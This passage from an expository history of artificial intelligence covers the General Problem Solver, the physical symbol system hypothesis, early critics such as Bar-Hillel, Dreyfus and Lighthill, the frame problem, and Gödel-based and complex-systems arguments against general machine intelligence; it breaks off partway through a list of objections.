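Deutsch stressed that his principle is an empirical claim, which physics could contradict. Logic does not rule out a device that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop, which no Turing machine can do. If a new physical theory predicted such a device, experimenters could test the theory by running the programs that the device classified as never stopping. The theory would be wrong if one of them stopped. If brains used this kind of physics, no Turing machine could fully simulate them, but engineers might still be able to build a different machine that used the same physics.

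Someone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to deny either that the brain is a finite physical system or that a computer can simulate it. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny the second, arguing that nobody can model the brain adequately in mathematics. But the argument does not show that anyone will ever build such a machine. It leaves open whether scientists can measure a brain in enough detail, and whether there is an easier way to get the same abilities. It also allows the computer unlimited memory and time. A simulation a million times slower than a brain would need almost two years to simulate one minute of thought.

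The mathematician Max Newman made a similar point in a discussion with Turing in 1952. He said that in an hour or two one could write a program to find the best move in chess by analysing every possible game, but that it would take thousands of millions of years to produce the answer. Turing replied that time was "the one question which will involve all the real technical difficulty".

### The General Problem Solver

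Simulating a brain would not require understanding how intelligence works, but Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wanted to understand it. They looked for a method that people use on many kinds of problem and tried to turn it into a program. Newell and Simon (1975) recall in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* that they took many of their ideas from records of people thinking aloud as they solved problems. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) presented the result, which became known as the General Problem Solver, or GPS. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *GPS* describes the ambition as one program that could solve any problem, "given a suitable description of the problem".

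GPS used a method called means-ends analysis. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked out the most important difference, and looked in a table for an action that reduced differences of that kind. If the action was not yet possible, GPS set a new goal of bringing about the missing conditions and applied the same method to it.

Suppose a monkey is in the corner of a room, a box is by the window, and bananas hang out of reach in the middle. The monkey can walk, and when it is beside the box, it can push the box or climb onto it. It can take the bananas if it is on the box underneath them.

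| Goal | Difference | Action that would remove it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey has the bananas | It has nothing | Take the bananas | The box is in the wrong place and the monkey is not on it |
| Box is under the bananas | It is by the window | Push the box | The monkey is not beside it |
| Monkey is beside the box | It is in the corner | Walk to the window | Nothing |
| Monkey is on the box | It is on the floor | Climb the box | Nothing, once the box is in place |

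The solution is to walk to the window, push the box to the middle, climb it and take the bananas. A person has to tell the program to treat the position of the box as more important than the height of the monkey. Otherwise the monkey climbs up while the box is still by the window and then cannot push it.

People also had to give GPS a way of describing situations, a test for the goal, the possible actions and their conditions, the kinds of difference to look for, and the table linking differences to actions. The program's manual, *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963), gives one set of this information for logic problems and another for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. In the puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank.

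In *GPS*, Ernst and Newell (1969) tried the program on eleven kinds of task to find out how general its method was. The tasks included the monkey puzzle, the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, integration in calculus, parsing sentences and continuing series of letters. GPS could apply means-ends analysis to all of them, an unusual range for a program of the time, but Ernst and Newell had to prepare a separate representation for each one.

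For the missionaries and cannibals, the representation records how many people are on each bank and where the boat is. A relevant difference is that someone is on the wrong bank, and the actions are boat trips. For integration, the representation records a formula. A relevant difference is that the formula still contains an integral sign, and the actions replace one expression with another. A test that counts people on a river bank doesn't work on a formula. Ernst and Newell also found that generality conflicted with power. A representation had to be flexible enough to express many tasks, but simple enough for the program to find useful differences in it.

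GPS could not read a new puzzle in English and work out its own representation of it, and solving one kind of task did not make it better at the next. In Chollet's terms, the people who prepared the tasks supplied much of each solution as priors. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *Allen Newell* (1997), Newell increasingly worked to overcome the inflexibility of GPS and similar programs, and in his last decade he concentrated on a system called Soar.

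### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon made a broader claim in their Turing Award lecture, delivered in October 1975 and published in 1976: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

In their sense, symbols are physical patterns, such as patterns of electric charge in a computer's memory. A physical symbol system combines them into expressions, which it can create, change, copy and delete. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to act in ways that depend on it. In the monkey puzzle, one expression might record that the box is by the window. Others designate processes the system can carry out, such as pushing the box.

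"Necessary" means that every system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence. By "general intelligent action" Newell and Simon meant action with the same scope as human action, within some limits of speed and complexity, which is close to the usual meaning of AGI.

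The argument from physics does not depend on this hypothesis, because someone could simulate a brain cell by cell without finding anything in it that worked like a symbol. Newell and Simon acknowledged that they had no logical proof of the hypothesis and that evidence could show it was wrong. They compared it to the germ theory of disease, which gave researchers a kind of cause to look for before anyone had identified most germs.

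As evidence that symbols are sufficient for general intelligence, Newell and Simon cited programs that played chess, interpreted pictures, handled language or designed things. Most of these programs did only one kind of task, so they were better evidence that symbols are enough for many narrow abilities. Newell and Simon said that how a system finds its own representation of a new problem was "still very much on the frontier" of research. Their evidence that symbols are necessary was that programs had modelled human problem-solving and that no rival theory was equally specific.

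Whether neural networks are now such a rival depends on what counts as a symbol. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* reports David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau's objection that if every pattern of 0s and 1s is a symbol, only "a dualist or some other sort of mystic" would deny that symbols are sufficient. The hypothesis would then claim only that intelligence can exist in digital form. On a stricter reading, symbols must stand for things. A network's knowledge may be spread over billions of parameters, none of which stands for anything by itself. If such a network had general intelligence, it would be evidence against the claim that symbols are necessary, unless researchers found something inside it that functioned as symbols.

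### The ten-year predictions of 1957

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the published version of a talk Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon and Newell declared that the world already contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. They set no date for this, but they made four other predictions for the next ten years, none of which had clearly come true by November 1967.

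| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | May 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, although the title was not at stake |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996 at the earliest, when William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. By September 2026 at the latest, with OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem |
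| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date. In 1997 listeners at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's program for Bach, but they were judging an imitation |
| Psychologists will express most of their theories as programs, or as descriptions of what programs are like | Not fulfilled. Programs became important in the study of thinking and memory, but most psychologists still state their theories in words or as statistical models |

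The chess prediction came true almost 30 years late. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) suggests that a field's leading experts may be so excited by its progress that they understate the difficulties.

Psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the talk, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount. One critic, the mathematician Richard Bellman, offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism" in a *Letter to the Editor* of the journal that had published the talk. The principle was never to make negative predictions.

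Simon still stood by his predictions in 1998, when the philosopher William Rapaport emailed him to ask where the one about chess had appeared. Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). In the talk itself, though, he had warned that there were still very few successful programs of this kind.

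## The early critics and why success on small problems did not extend

By 1957, when Simon made his predictions, programs had proved theorems in elementary logic and played legal but poor chess. Simon assumed that similar methods would work on the whole range of problems people deal with. Several critics disagreed. They thought the early programs succeeded because someone had already decided which facts and moves mattered, which nobody does for us in everyday life.

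### What a translator has to know

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation for years before he turned against its main goal. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) imagined a story in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen."

Bar-Hillel's example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," where the box is a child's toy box. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator will almost always need a different word for each. English readers choose the playpen without noticing, because they know that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen. No dictionary or grammar of the time contained this information, and Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to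 choose correctly.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had suggested that enough of the surrounding words would settle the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel replied that this holds only for intelligent readers. A program that assumes that a pen mentioned near an inkstand is for writing will be right about "The pen was in the inkstand" and wrong about "The inkstand was in the pen".

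When his colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge, Bar-Hillel answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he considered a fantasy. In a sense, people know infinitely many facts. If you know that a room has exactly eight chairs, you also know that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. You work these facts out when you need them. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to do so when a person would.

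He admitted that such sentences might be rare, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he thought people underestimated how much work remained. A program might reduce the possible English versions of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty, for example by settling sixteen words and leaving three options for each of the other four (3<sup>4</sup> = 81). The remaining choices are the hard ones, so the program has done less of the job than this reduction suggests. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) counted himself among a growing minority who were quite certain that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of a qualified human translator's work.

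### Dreyfus and the sense of relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus extended this criticism to the whole field. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, recruited him through his brother Stuart to evaluate the work of Newell and Simon. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) found that work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had in each case had an early success and then stalled. In October 1960, for example, a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program in 35 moves.

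Some researchers defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that by that definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flying to the moon. He later called this mistake the first-step fallacy and returned to it in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012).

To explain why the programs stalled, Dreyfus looked at how people choose a chess move. A player who was thinking aloud first noticed that his opponent's rook was undefended, then worked out what would happen if he attacked it. Programs could do the second step, which Dreyfus called "counting out". But he thought the player could not have found the rook by checking every piece in turn, since players seem to consider fewer than 100 positions before a move. Dreyfus said the player had "zeroed in" on the rook, and suggested that cues from all over the board stay at the edge of a player's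 awareness and make some areas look promising or dangerous. If the player had found the rook by counting out unconsciously, quickly and well, it would be odd for him to switch to a slow conscious version halfway through.

The rules of chess limit what can matter in a game. Bettors usually consider a horse's age, jockey and past races, and Dreyfus granted that a machine restricted to such facts might do better than the average bettor. But the result of a race may depend on something nobody would think to list, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a recent fight between the jockey and the owner. A program with a fixed list would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race, and checking every such fact would take forever.

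Dreyfus therefore expected digital computers to do well at some kinds of activity and not at others.

| Kind of activity | Examples | Prospects for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Looking up words one by one in a dictionary | Good |
| Simple formal problems | Noughts and crosses, draughts, elementary logic | Good |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go, planning a difficult proof | Slight |
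| Open-ended activities that depend on context | Understanding ordinary language, solving riddles, recognising distorted patterns | None |

He was too pessimistic about complex formal problems, as Deep Blue showed. He argued that any method of ignoring unpromising chess moves would sometimes discard the winning one, so there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. But people also overlook winning moves, so he was holding machines to a standard that people don't meet.

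In his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus attacked the assumption that skilled people must be following rules, perhaps unconsciously. Rules might describe a skill even if the skilled person does not use them, just as equations describe the paths of the planets even though the planets do not solve equations. Dreyfus thought that people's sense of what matters comes from having a body and needs and from growing up in a human society, and that nobody could write it down as a list of facts.

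Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain, but he pointed out that nobody knew the equations and that solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long.

Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, in 1968. But some researchers had never shared Simon's optimism. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, recalled that his 1958 plan for programs with common sense had looked difficult to him from the start.

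### The frame problem

McCarthy wanted to write everyday knowledge as sentences in logic, from which a program could prove that a plan would work. In 1969 he and Patrick Hayes described an obstacle that they called the frame problem. One of their examples is a phone call. Suppose a program knows that:

- John has a telephone and a phone book, and Mary's number is in the book.
- Mary is at home.
- Anyone who looks up a listed number then knows it.
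- Anyone who has a telephone and dials the number of a person who is at home will get to talk to that person.

The program cannot prove that the obvious plan, in which John looks up Mary's number and dials it, will work. Its facts include that John has a telephone before he opens the phone book, but they don't imply that he still has one afterwards, or that Mary is still at home. McCarthy and Hayes had to add a statement that looking up a number changes neither of these things.

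For each action, a program may need a separate statement for every fact that the action leaves unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that could be almost 100,000 statements.

A natural remedy is to let the program assume that nothing changes unless it has information to the contrary. In ordinary logic, new information never cancels a conclusion, so researchers developed "non-monotonic" logics in which it can. McCarthy (1985) considered this narrow frame problem essentially solved and wanted another name for the more general problem that people had also begun to call the frame problem.

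The general problem is finding what is relevant among everything one knows. Moving a table also moves the vase on it and may block a door. A phone call to Mary can fail because someone has torn a page out of the phone book, the line is out of order or she has suddenly fallen ill, and one can always think of another reason. A program can assume that calls normally work, but it still has to identify any stored fact that makes a particular call an exception.

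The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that when people decide what to believe, anything they know may be relevant, even if it comes from a different subject. For example, a detective who knows that lily pollen stains cloth may realise from a yellow mark on a witness's sleeve that the witness is lying about having stayed out of a room with lilies in it. People also prefer beliefs that make their whole view of the world simpler, and nobody can judge that by looking at one fact at a time. A program would take too long to check everything it knows, so it needs some way to choose what to check.

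Fodor later argued against simply assuming that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle in the universe while his refrigerator is on, so switching on the refrigerator changes a fact about every particle. The assumption works only if the program leaves out facts like these, so someone must already have decided which facts are worth recording. The designer of a narrow program can make this decision for it, but a machine with general intelligence would often have to make it for itself.

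People do not meet Fodor's standard either, since they often fail to connect things they know. A machine would only have to find the relevant facts about as often as a person does. This lower standard makes the task easier but does not explain how a machine could do it.

### Combinatorial explosion and the Lighthill report

A program could try to find the relevant facts by testing combinations of facts. Suppose a problem can be solved with the right three facts, and a computer tests a million groups of three every second.

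| Facts the program knows | Possible groups of three | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 162,000 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,000 | 166 million | 3 minutes |
| 10,000 | 167 billion | 46 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 5,300 years |

A method that works instantly on a small problem can therefore be useless on a large one. Faster computers help less than one might expect. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking four moves ahead means examining about 1.5 million positions (35<sup>4</sup>). A computer a thousand times as fast can look less than two moves further in the same time.

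The mathematician James Lighthill named this combinatorial explosion as the general cause of the field's disappointments. The Science Research Council, the main funder of scientific research at British universities, had asked him for an outsider's view of AI, and he spent two months on it. The council published his survey with comments by other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The survey was less independent than it appeared. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council steered Lighthill at the start, and that throughout his career he believed the best research was closely tied to practical problems.

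Lighthill approved of automation for specific purposes and of computer models of the brain and mind. He criticized the work in between, which he called "building robots", a label he also applied to programs that played chess or solved puzzles. He concluded that these programs worked only when programmers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem. One of his examples of successful automation was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements. Dreyfus (1998) similarly said in a lecture at the University of Houston that DENDRAL succeeded because its task required no common sense.

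Lighthill wrote that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever". He reported that most people who had studied the work thought it unrealistic to expect one in the 20th century. This forecast was much more accurate than Simon's, but Lighthill was wrong to think that machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach".

The program that most impressed Lighthill was Terry Winograd's, which could discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table and carry out instructions to stack them. It used stored information about the blocks to interpret ambiguous sentences. But even a slow conversation about this tiny world required a large computer and very sophisticated programming, and Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the same methods from working on a much wider range of subjects.

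Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, objected in the same volume that Lighthill had not consulted the leading American researchers. He also thought Lighthill had mistaken the equipment for the science. Michie's colleagues built robots to test theories of intelligence, just as engineers build wind tunnels to test theories of aerodynamics.

In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, McCarthy wrote that he wanted to study how problems can be solved, whoever or whatever solves them. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system for aircraft that used only conventional engineering. McCarthy replied that this system relied on radio signals and a clear runway, and that a plane would need AI to find and land on a dirt strip that might have cows and potholes. He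 added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed many ways of reducing it.

But McCarthy agreed with some of the criticism. He wrote that too many researchers got a computer to do something new and published the fact without explaining what it showed about intelligence. Others had announced general schemes supposed to handle any problem once someone supplied the relevant knowledge, and he named the General Problem Solver as one that had failed. He still thought one such scheme would probably turn out to be adequate, and he did not see the poor results of general programs so far as a reason to give up on the subject.

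Funding for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up, as Bushell (2025) recounts in *Brain boxes*. Some research continued, but the academic establishment did not regain confidence in the field for almost a decade, until a 1982 review led to new funding under the government's Alvey Programme. But Lighthill claimed in a 1982 letter, quoted by Agar, that the reorganisation after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish".

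### Which objections apply to machines that learn

Several of these objections concern knowledge that people write down for a machine. The frame problem in its narrow sense arises for programs that reason from explicit statements about actions. Bar-Hillel's objection to a universal encyclopedia assumes that someone would have to compile it. A large language model learns facts such as that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens by learning to predict text, without anyone entering them by hand. Weaver was therefore partly right that the surrounding words are enough to determine a word's meaning, but only for a machine that has already learned from trillions of other words.

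In 1965 Dreyfus allowed for a different kind of machine. He quoted a suggestion by Claude Shannon, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, that tasks such as translation might need a computer whose individual components do not have simple, easily described functions. This is a fair description of a neural network. But neural networks run on ordinary digital computers, which Dreyfus had thought incapable of such work because he mistook a limit of explicit rules for a limit of the computers that ran them.

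In a 1988 essay, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus contrasted symbolic AI with neural networks, whose designers took learning rather than problem solving as the model of intelligence. The brothers welcomed this alternative to explicit rules but doubted that networks would generalise as people do. A network can fit all its examples and still extend them in a way that no person would. In a 2016 demonstration, researchers deliberately trained a program on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. The program then labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The brothers thought that a network might need a human-like body, needs and emotions to share our sense of which similarities matter.

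Language models now translate "The box was in the pen" correctly. This refutes the claim that no program could do so, but it is weak evidence of common sense, because the sentence and its explanation have been in print since 1960. Less familiar sentences make a better test. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using pairs of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and the same sentence with "small" in place of "big". The reader has to say what "it" refers to in each. By 2019, language models with extra training on such sentences got more than 90% right, although the wording of some sentences gave accidental clues.

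In *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) judged that neural networks had overtaken people in three of the four areas where Dreyfus had seen stagnation, the exception being problem solving. Language models have since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, which makes that exception hard to defend.

Language models also avoid some of the combinatorial explosion. In the standard design, the model compares each token of its input with the others, so 1,000 tokens require up to a million comparisons and 2,000 require up to four million. The number of comparisons rises quickly, but much more slowly than the number of possible combinations. If a report on a horse race mentions that the jockey fought with the owner, the model can use that detail even though no programmer listed fights as a relevant factor.

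If the report does not mention the fight, the model has to generate a question about the jockey without that clue. Fodor's problem remains here, because which questions the model generates depends on its training, and that training may fail in a situation unlike any it covered.

The first-step fallacy can apply to any kind of machine, so the success of language models does not by itself show that the same approach will lead to general intelligence. But a small first success can also come from the right approach. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, learned to distinguish cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. Today's language models descend from that work, after six decades of better training methods and enormous increases in data and computing power.

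## Arguments that general machine intelligence is impossible

Dreyfus doubted that particular methods would lead to general intelligence, but other critics have argued that no method could. The best-known argument of this kind relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A more recent one starts from how unpredictable living things and societies are.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of starting statements, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them, all exact enough for a computer to check every step of a proof. The system is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its negation. Gödel proved that every consistent formal system that can handle the addition and multiplication of whole numbers is incomplete, meaning that some true statement about whole numbers has no proof within the system.

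To show this, Gödel turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Suppose we give the symbol "0" the code 1 and the symbol "=" the code 2. The formula 0 = 0 then has the codes 1, 2 and 1. If we use these as powers of the first three prime numbers, we get 2<sup>1</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup> × 5<sup>1</sup> = 90, and we can recover the formula by factorising 90. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can have a number too. "This list is a proof of that formula" then becomes a statement about two numbers, which the system can express.

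Gödel used this to construct a formula, G, that means "No number is the code of a proof of G", or more simply "G is unprovable in this system". If there were a proof of G, the system could also prove that this proof exists. That statement is the negation of G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of G. That is what G means, so G is true.

### Lucas's argument against machine minds

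The Oxford philosopher John Lucas thought that this theorem proves that minds are not machines. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows:

1. A machine has a limited number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation.
2. Someone with enough paper could write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules. The statements of arithmetic that the machine can produce as true are then the ones that the resulting formal system can prove.
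3. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, this system has a Gödel formula, which the machine cannot produce as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the formula is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.

An engineer could add the missing formula to the machine's axioms, but this would create a different machine with a new Gödel formula. The engineer could also program the machine to keep adding its own Gödel formulas. But a finite rule has to generate this endless series, and the system that includes the rule has another Gödel formula.

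Turing had already replied to an earlier version of this argument that a person who defeats one machine in this way has not defeated all machines at once. Lucas answered that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. He argued that anyone who thinks the mind is a machine should be able to say which machine it is, and that any difference between the mind and that machine, however trivial, would prove them wrong. In *Satan stultified*, Lucas (1968) called his argument a "schema of disproof" for any particular version of the claim, rather than a direct proof that the mind is more than a machine.

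### Do people know that they are consistent?

The weak point is the claim that a person can see that the formula G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if the system is consistent*, and the machine can prove this conditional statement too. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. The person therefore has an advantage over the machine only if the person knows that the machine is consistent.

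People have good reasons to trust simple systems of arithmetic. But suppose neuroscientists gave a mathematician a billion lines of code and said that it reproduced her own reasoning. A computer could construct the code's Gödel formula for her. To know that the formula was true, she would have to know that the code could never lead to a contradiction, and she would probably have no idea whether it could.

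Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, accuses Lucas of using "prove" in two senses. The machine cannot derive its Gödel formula from its own axioms and rules, but neither can Lucas. At best he can give an informal argument from outside the system, and Gödel did not show that machines cannot do the same. Benacerraf concludes that Gödel's theorem at most refutes a combination of views, and that philosophers still have to argue about which of them to give up. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* summarises his conclusion as the claim that either no formal system captures all of human arithmetic, or people cannot understand the one that does.

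Gödel argued similarly in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. His theorem alone does not settle which of these is true.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Gödel's theorem does not apply to inconsistent systems, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including the Gödel formula. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". He argued that people withdraw one of two contradictory statements when they notice the conflict, whereas an inconsistent machine would affirm both, along with every other statement.

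This is a fair description of people, but a machine could also make mistakes and correct them. Turing had pointed out in 1950 that people give wrong answers too. Lucas thought that a self-correcting machine would still be subject to Gödel's theorem. But the theorem concerns sets of statements that a program can list. If a machine can later withdraw a statement, there may be no program that lists exactly the statements the machine will keep for good. The theorem in its usual form would then not apply to those statements.

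People may also have such blind spots. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, and nobody concludes from this that other people have a kind of mind that he lacked.

### Penrose's version

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His version was more careful about what people can know. He concluded that mathematicians do not find out what is true by using an algorithm that they could know to be sound, meaning that everything it proves is true.

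As Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out, a supporter of AI can accept that conclusion. Our reasoning might follow a sound program that is too complicated for us to recognise as sound. If we are machines, Gödel's theorem would lead us to expect exactly this. But Penrose's second book also contained a new argument, which Chalmers considered much better and which most other critics had missed. In simplified form, it runs:

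1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all the methods of proof available to me. For short, "I am F".
2. I know that my methods are sound, so F must be sound. F′, which is F together with the statement "I am F", must then be sound too.
3. The Gödel formula of F′ is therefore true.
4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel formula.
5. But I have just worked out that this formula is true, using only my own methods and the assumption that I am F. F′ has those same resources, so it should be able to prove the formula.
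6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whichever formal system F may be.

This argument does not require anyone to inspect a billion lines of code. Chalmers replied that the contradiction comes from the claim that I know my own methods are sound, and arises even without the assumption that I am a machine. Consider a sentence S that means "I do not believe S", where believing something means being completely certain of it. If I believed S, it would be false, and my beliefs would be unsound. So if my beliefs are sound, I do not believe S, which makes S true. If I am certain that my beliefs are sound, I can follow this reasoning and become certain of S. But then S is false, and my beliefs are unsound. Chalmers concluded that we may be sound, but we cannot be completely certain of it.

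Penrose (1996) answered that paradoxes like this arise only when a reasoner may have beliefs about anything. He limited his argument to statements that a particular computation never stops. S is not such a statement, so someone who made only statements of this kind, and was always correct, could trust them without contradiction. This avoids the paradox, but the argument still requires certainty that human methods of proof never give a wrong answer about such computations.

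The computer scientist Drew McDermott questioned whether anyone can be certain that mathematical reasoning is sound. He pointed to Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, in which nobody found the error until 1890. Penrose replied that such errors can be corrected, and that Kempe's attempt supplied an important ingredient of the successful proof in 1976. He said his concern was what mathematicians can perceive in principle, and he warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, the whole of science would collapse.

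But a machine with general intelligence only has to match real mathematicians. Penrose conceded that it might not seem unreasonable to think that real mathematicians are computational even though the ideal they strive for is not. He then asked how they could come close to that ideal. They may do so by checking each other's work and correcting mistakes, which machines can also do.

Penrose also had a reply to the suggestion that our minds follow an algorithm too complicated for us to understand. He argued that if engineers built a robot mathematician, they would know the procedures they had used, however complicated the finished robot was. This is true of today's neural networks, whose developers know how they trained them. But developers can know how they trained a system without knowing that all its conclusions will be true. Penrose also doubted that natural selection could have produced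 such an algorithm, since our remote ancestors had no use for advanced mathematics. He thought selection would have favoured a general ability to understand, but he gave no independent reason why that ability could not be computational.

Penrose inferred that the brain must use physics that no computer can simulate, though he admitted that nobody has yet discovered a theory of that physics. He suggested looking for it in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. If he is right, Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system is false. Critics doubt that quantum effects could matter in something as warm and soft as a brain.

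Even if the Gödel argument succeeded, it would be a weak objection to AGI. Lucas accepted that people could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and that machines would do some things better than human minds. He denied only that one machine could do everything a mind can do, and he admitted that the question it would fail was "rather niggling". A machine that could do every human job but could not establish the truth of its own Gödel formula would still be AGI in the usual sense. Lucas even allowed that a sufficiently complicated system of valves and relays might answer the Gödel question correctly, but he would then have said that its builders had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine.

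### Complex systems and a losing gamble

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a claim that would matter much more in practice. They argue that a computer can only carry out mathematical models, and that nobody can ever obtain an adequate model of human intelligence. They are strict materialists, so they do not claim that the mind is more than physical. They published the argument in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates it and answers objections.

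Landgrebe and Smith distinguish "logic systems", whose behaviour can be captured in explicit equations, from complex systems. The parts of a complex system depend on each other, energy constantly flows through it, its behaviour depends on context, and even the range of its possible states changes. Landgrebe and Smith regard human beings and their natural and social surroundings as complex systems, and argue that science can model these only partially and for limited purposes, however fast computers become.

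Landgrebe and Smith's mathematical argument centers on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average of one case over time equals the average of many cases at one time. For example, one die rolled a thousand times and a thousand dice rolled once will both average about 3.5. As an example of a process that is not ergodic, they borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters in which each flip of a fair coin multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6.

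The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, a loss of about 5% a round, since √0.9 is about 0.949. The gap between the group's average wealth and that of a player who wins half the time soon becomes enormous.

| Rounds played | Expected average wealth | Wealth of a typical (median) player |
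|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 |
| 10 | $163 | $59 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | $0.52 |

A few players with very long lucky runs account for almost all of the average. Someone who knew only the group's average would badly misjudge what is likely to happen to any one player.

Machine learning depends on a similar step from past cases to new ones. Training reduces a program's average error on a set of examples, and statistical theory can guarantee a similar error on new examples only if they come from the same distribution. A program trained on data up to 2019 to forecast airline bookings would have had no such guarantee in 2020, when the pandemic grounded most flights. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the future of people and societies never repeats the statistics of their past, so nobody can ever collect an adequate sample of human behaviour to train a machine on.

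The gamble does not support this conclusion, however. Its odds never change, so a program that watched a few hundred rounds could estimate them well. It could then advise players to stake only a quarter of their wealth each time, which turns the typical loss into a typical gain of about 0.6% a round. A process can therefore fail to be ergodic and still be easy to learn. Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that the example does not carry over to real complex systems. They need to show that the patterns in human life change so much that nothing learned from the past remains useful. Statistical theory does not guarantee that a program will succeed when the distribution changes, but that does not mean it must fail.

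### Replies to neural networks and brain simulation

Some people think that mathematics has answered this objection. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved versions of the universal approximation theorem. They showed that a neural network with a single layer of units between input and output can match any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as one likes, if it has enough units. For example, it can match a curve of temperature over a day, because a pair of units can produce a small bump at any chosen place, and enough bumps of the right heights will trace the whole curve. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what someone perceives to what they do, a large enough network could represent it.

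Landgrebe and Smith point out three limits of this theorem:

- It shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training on a finite amount of data will find it.
- It covers fixed functions on a bounded range of inputs, while living things and societies keep producing situations outside any earlier range.
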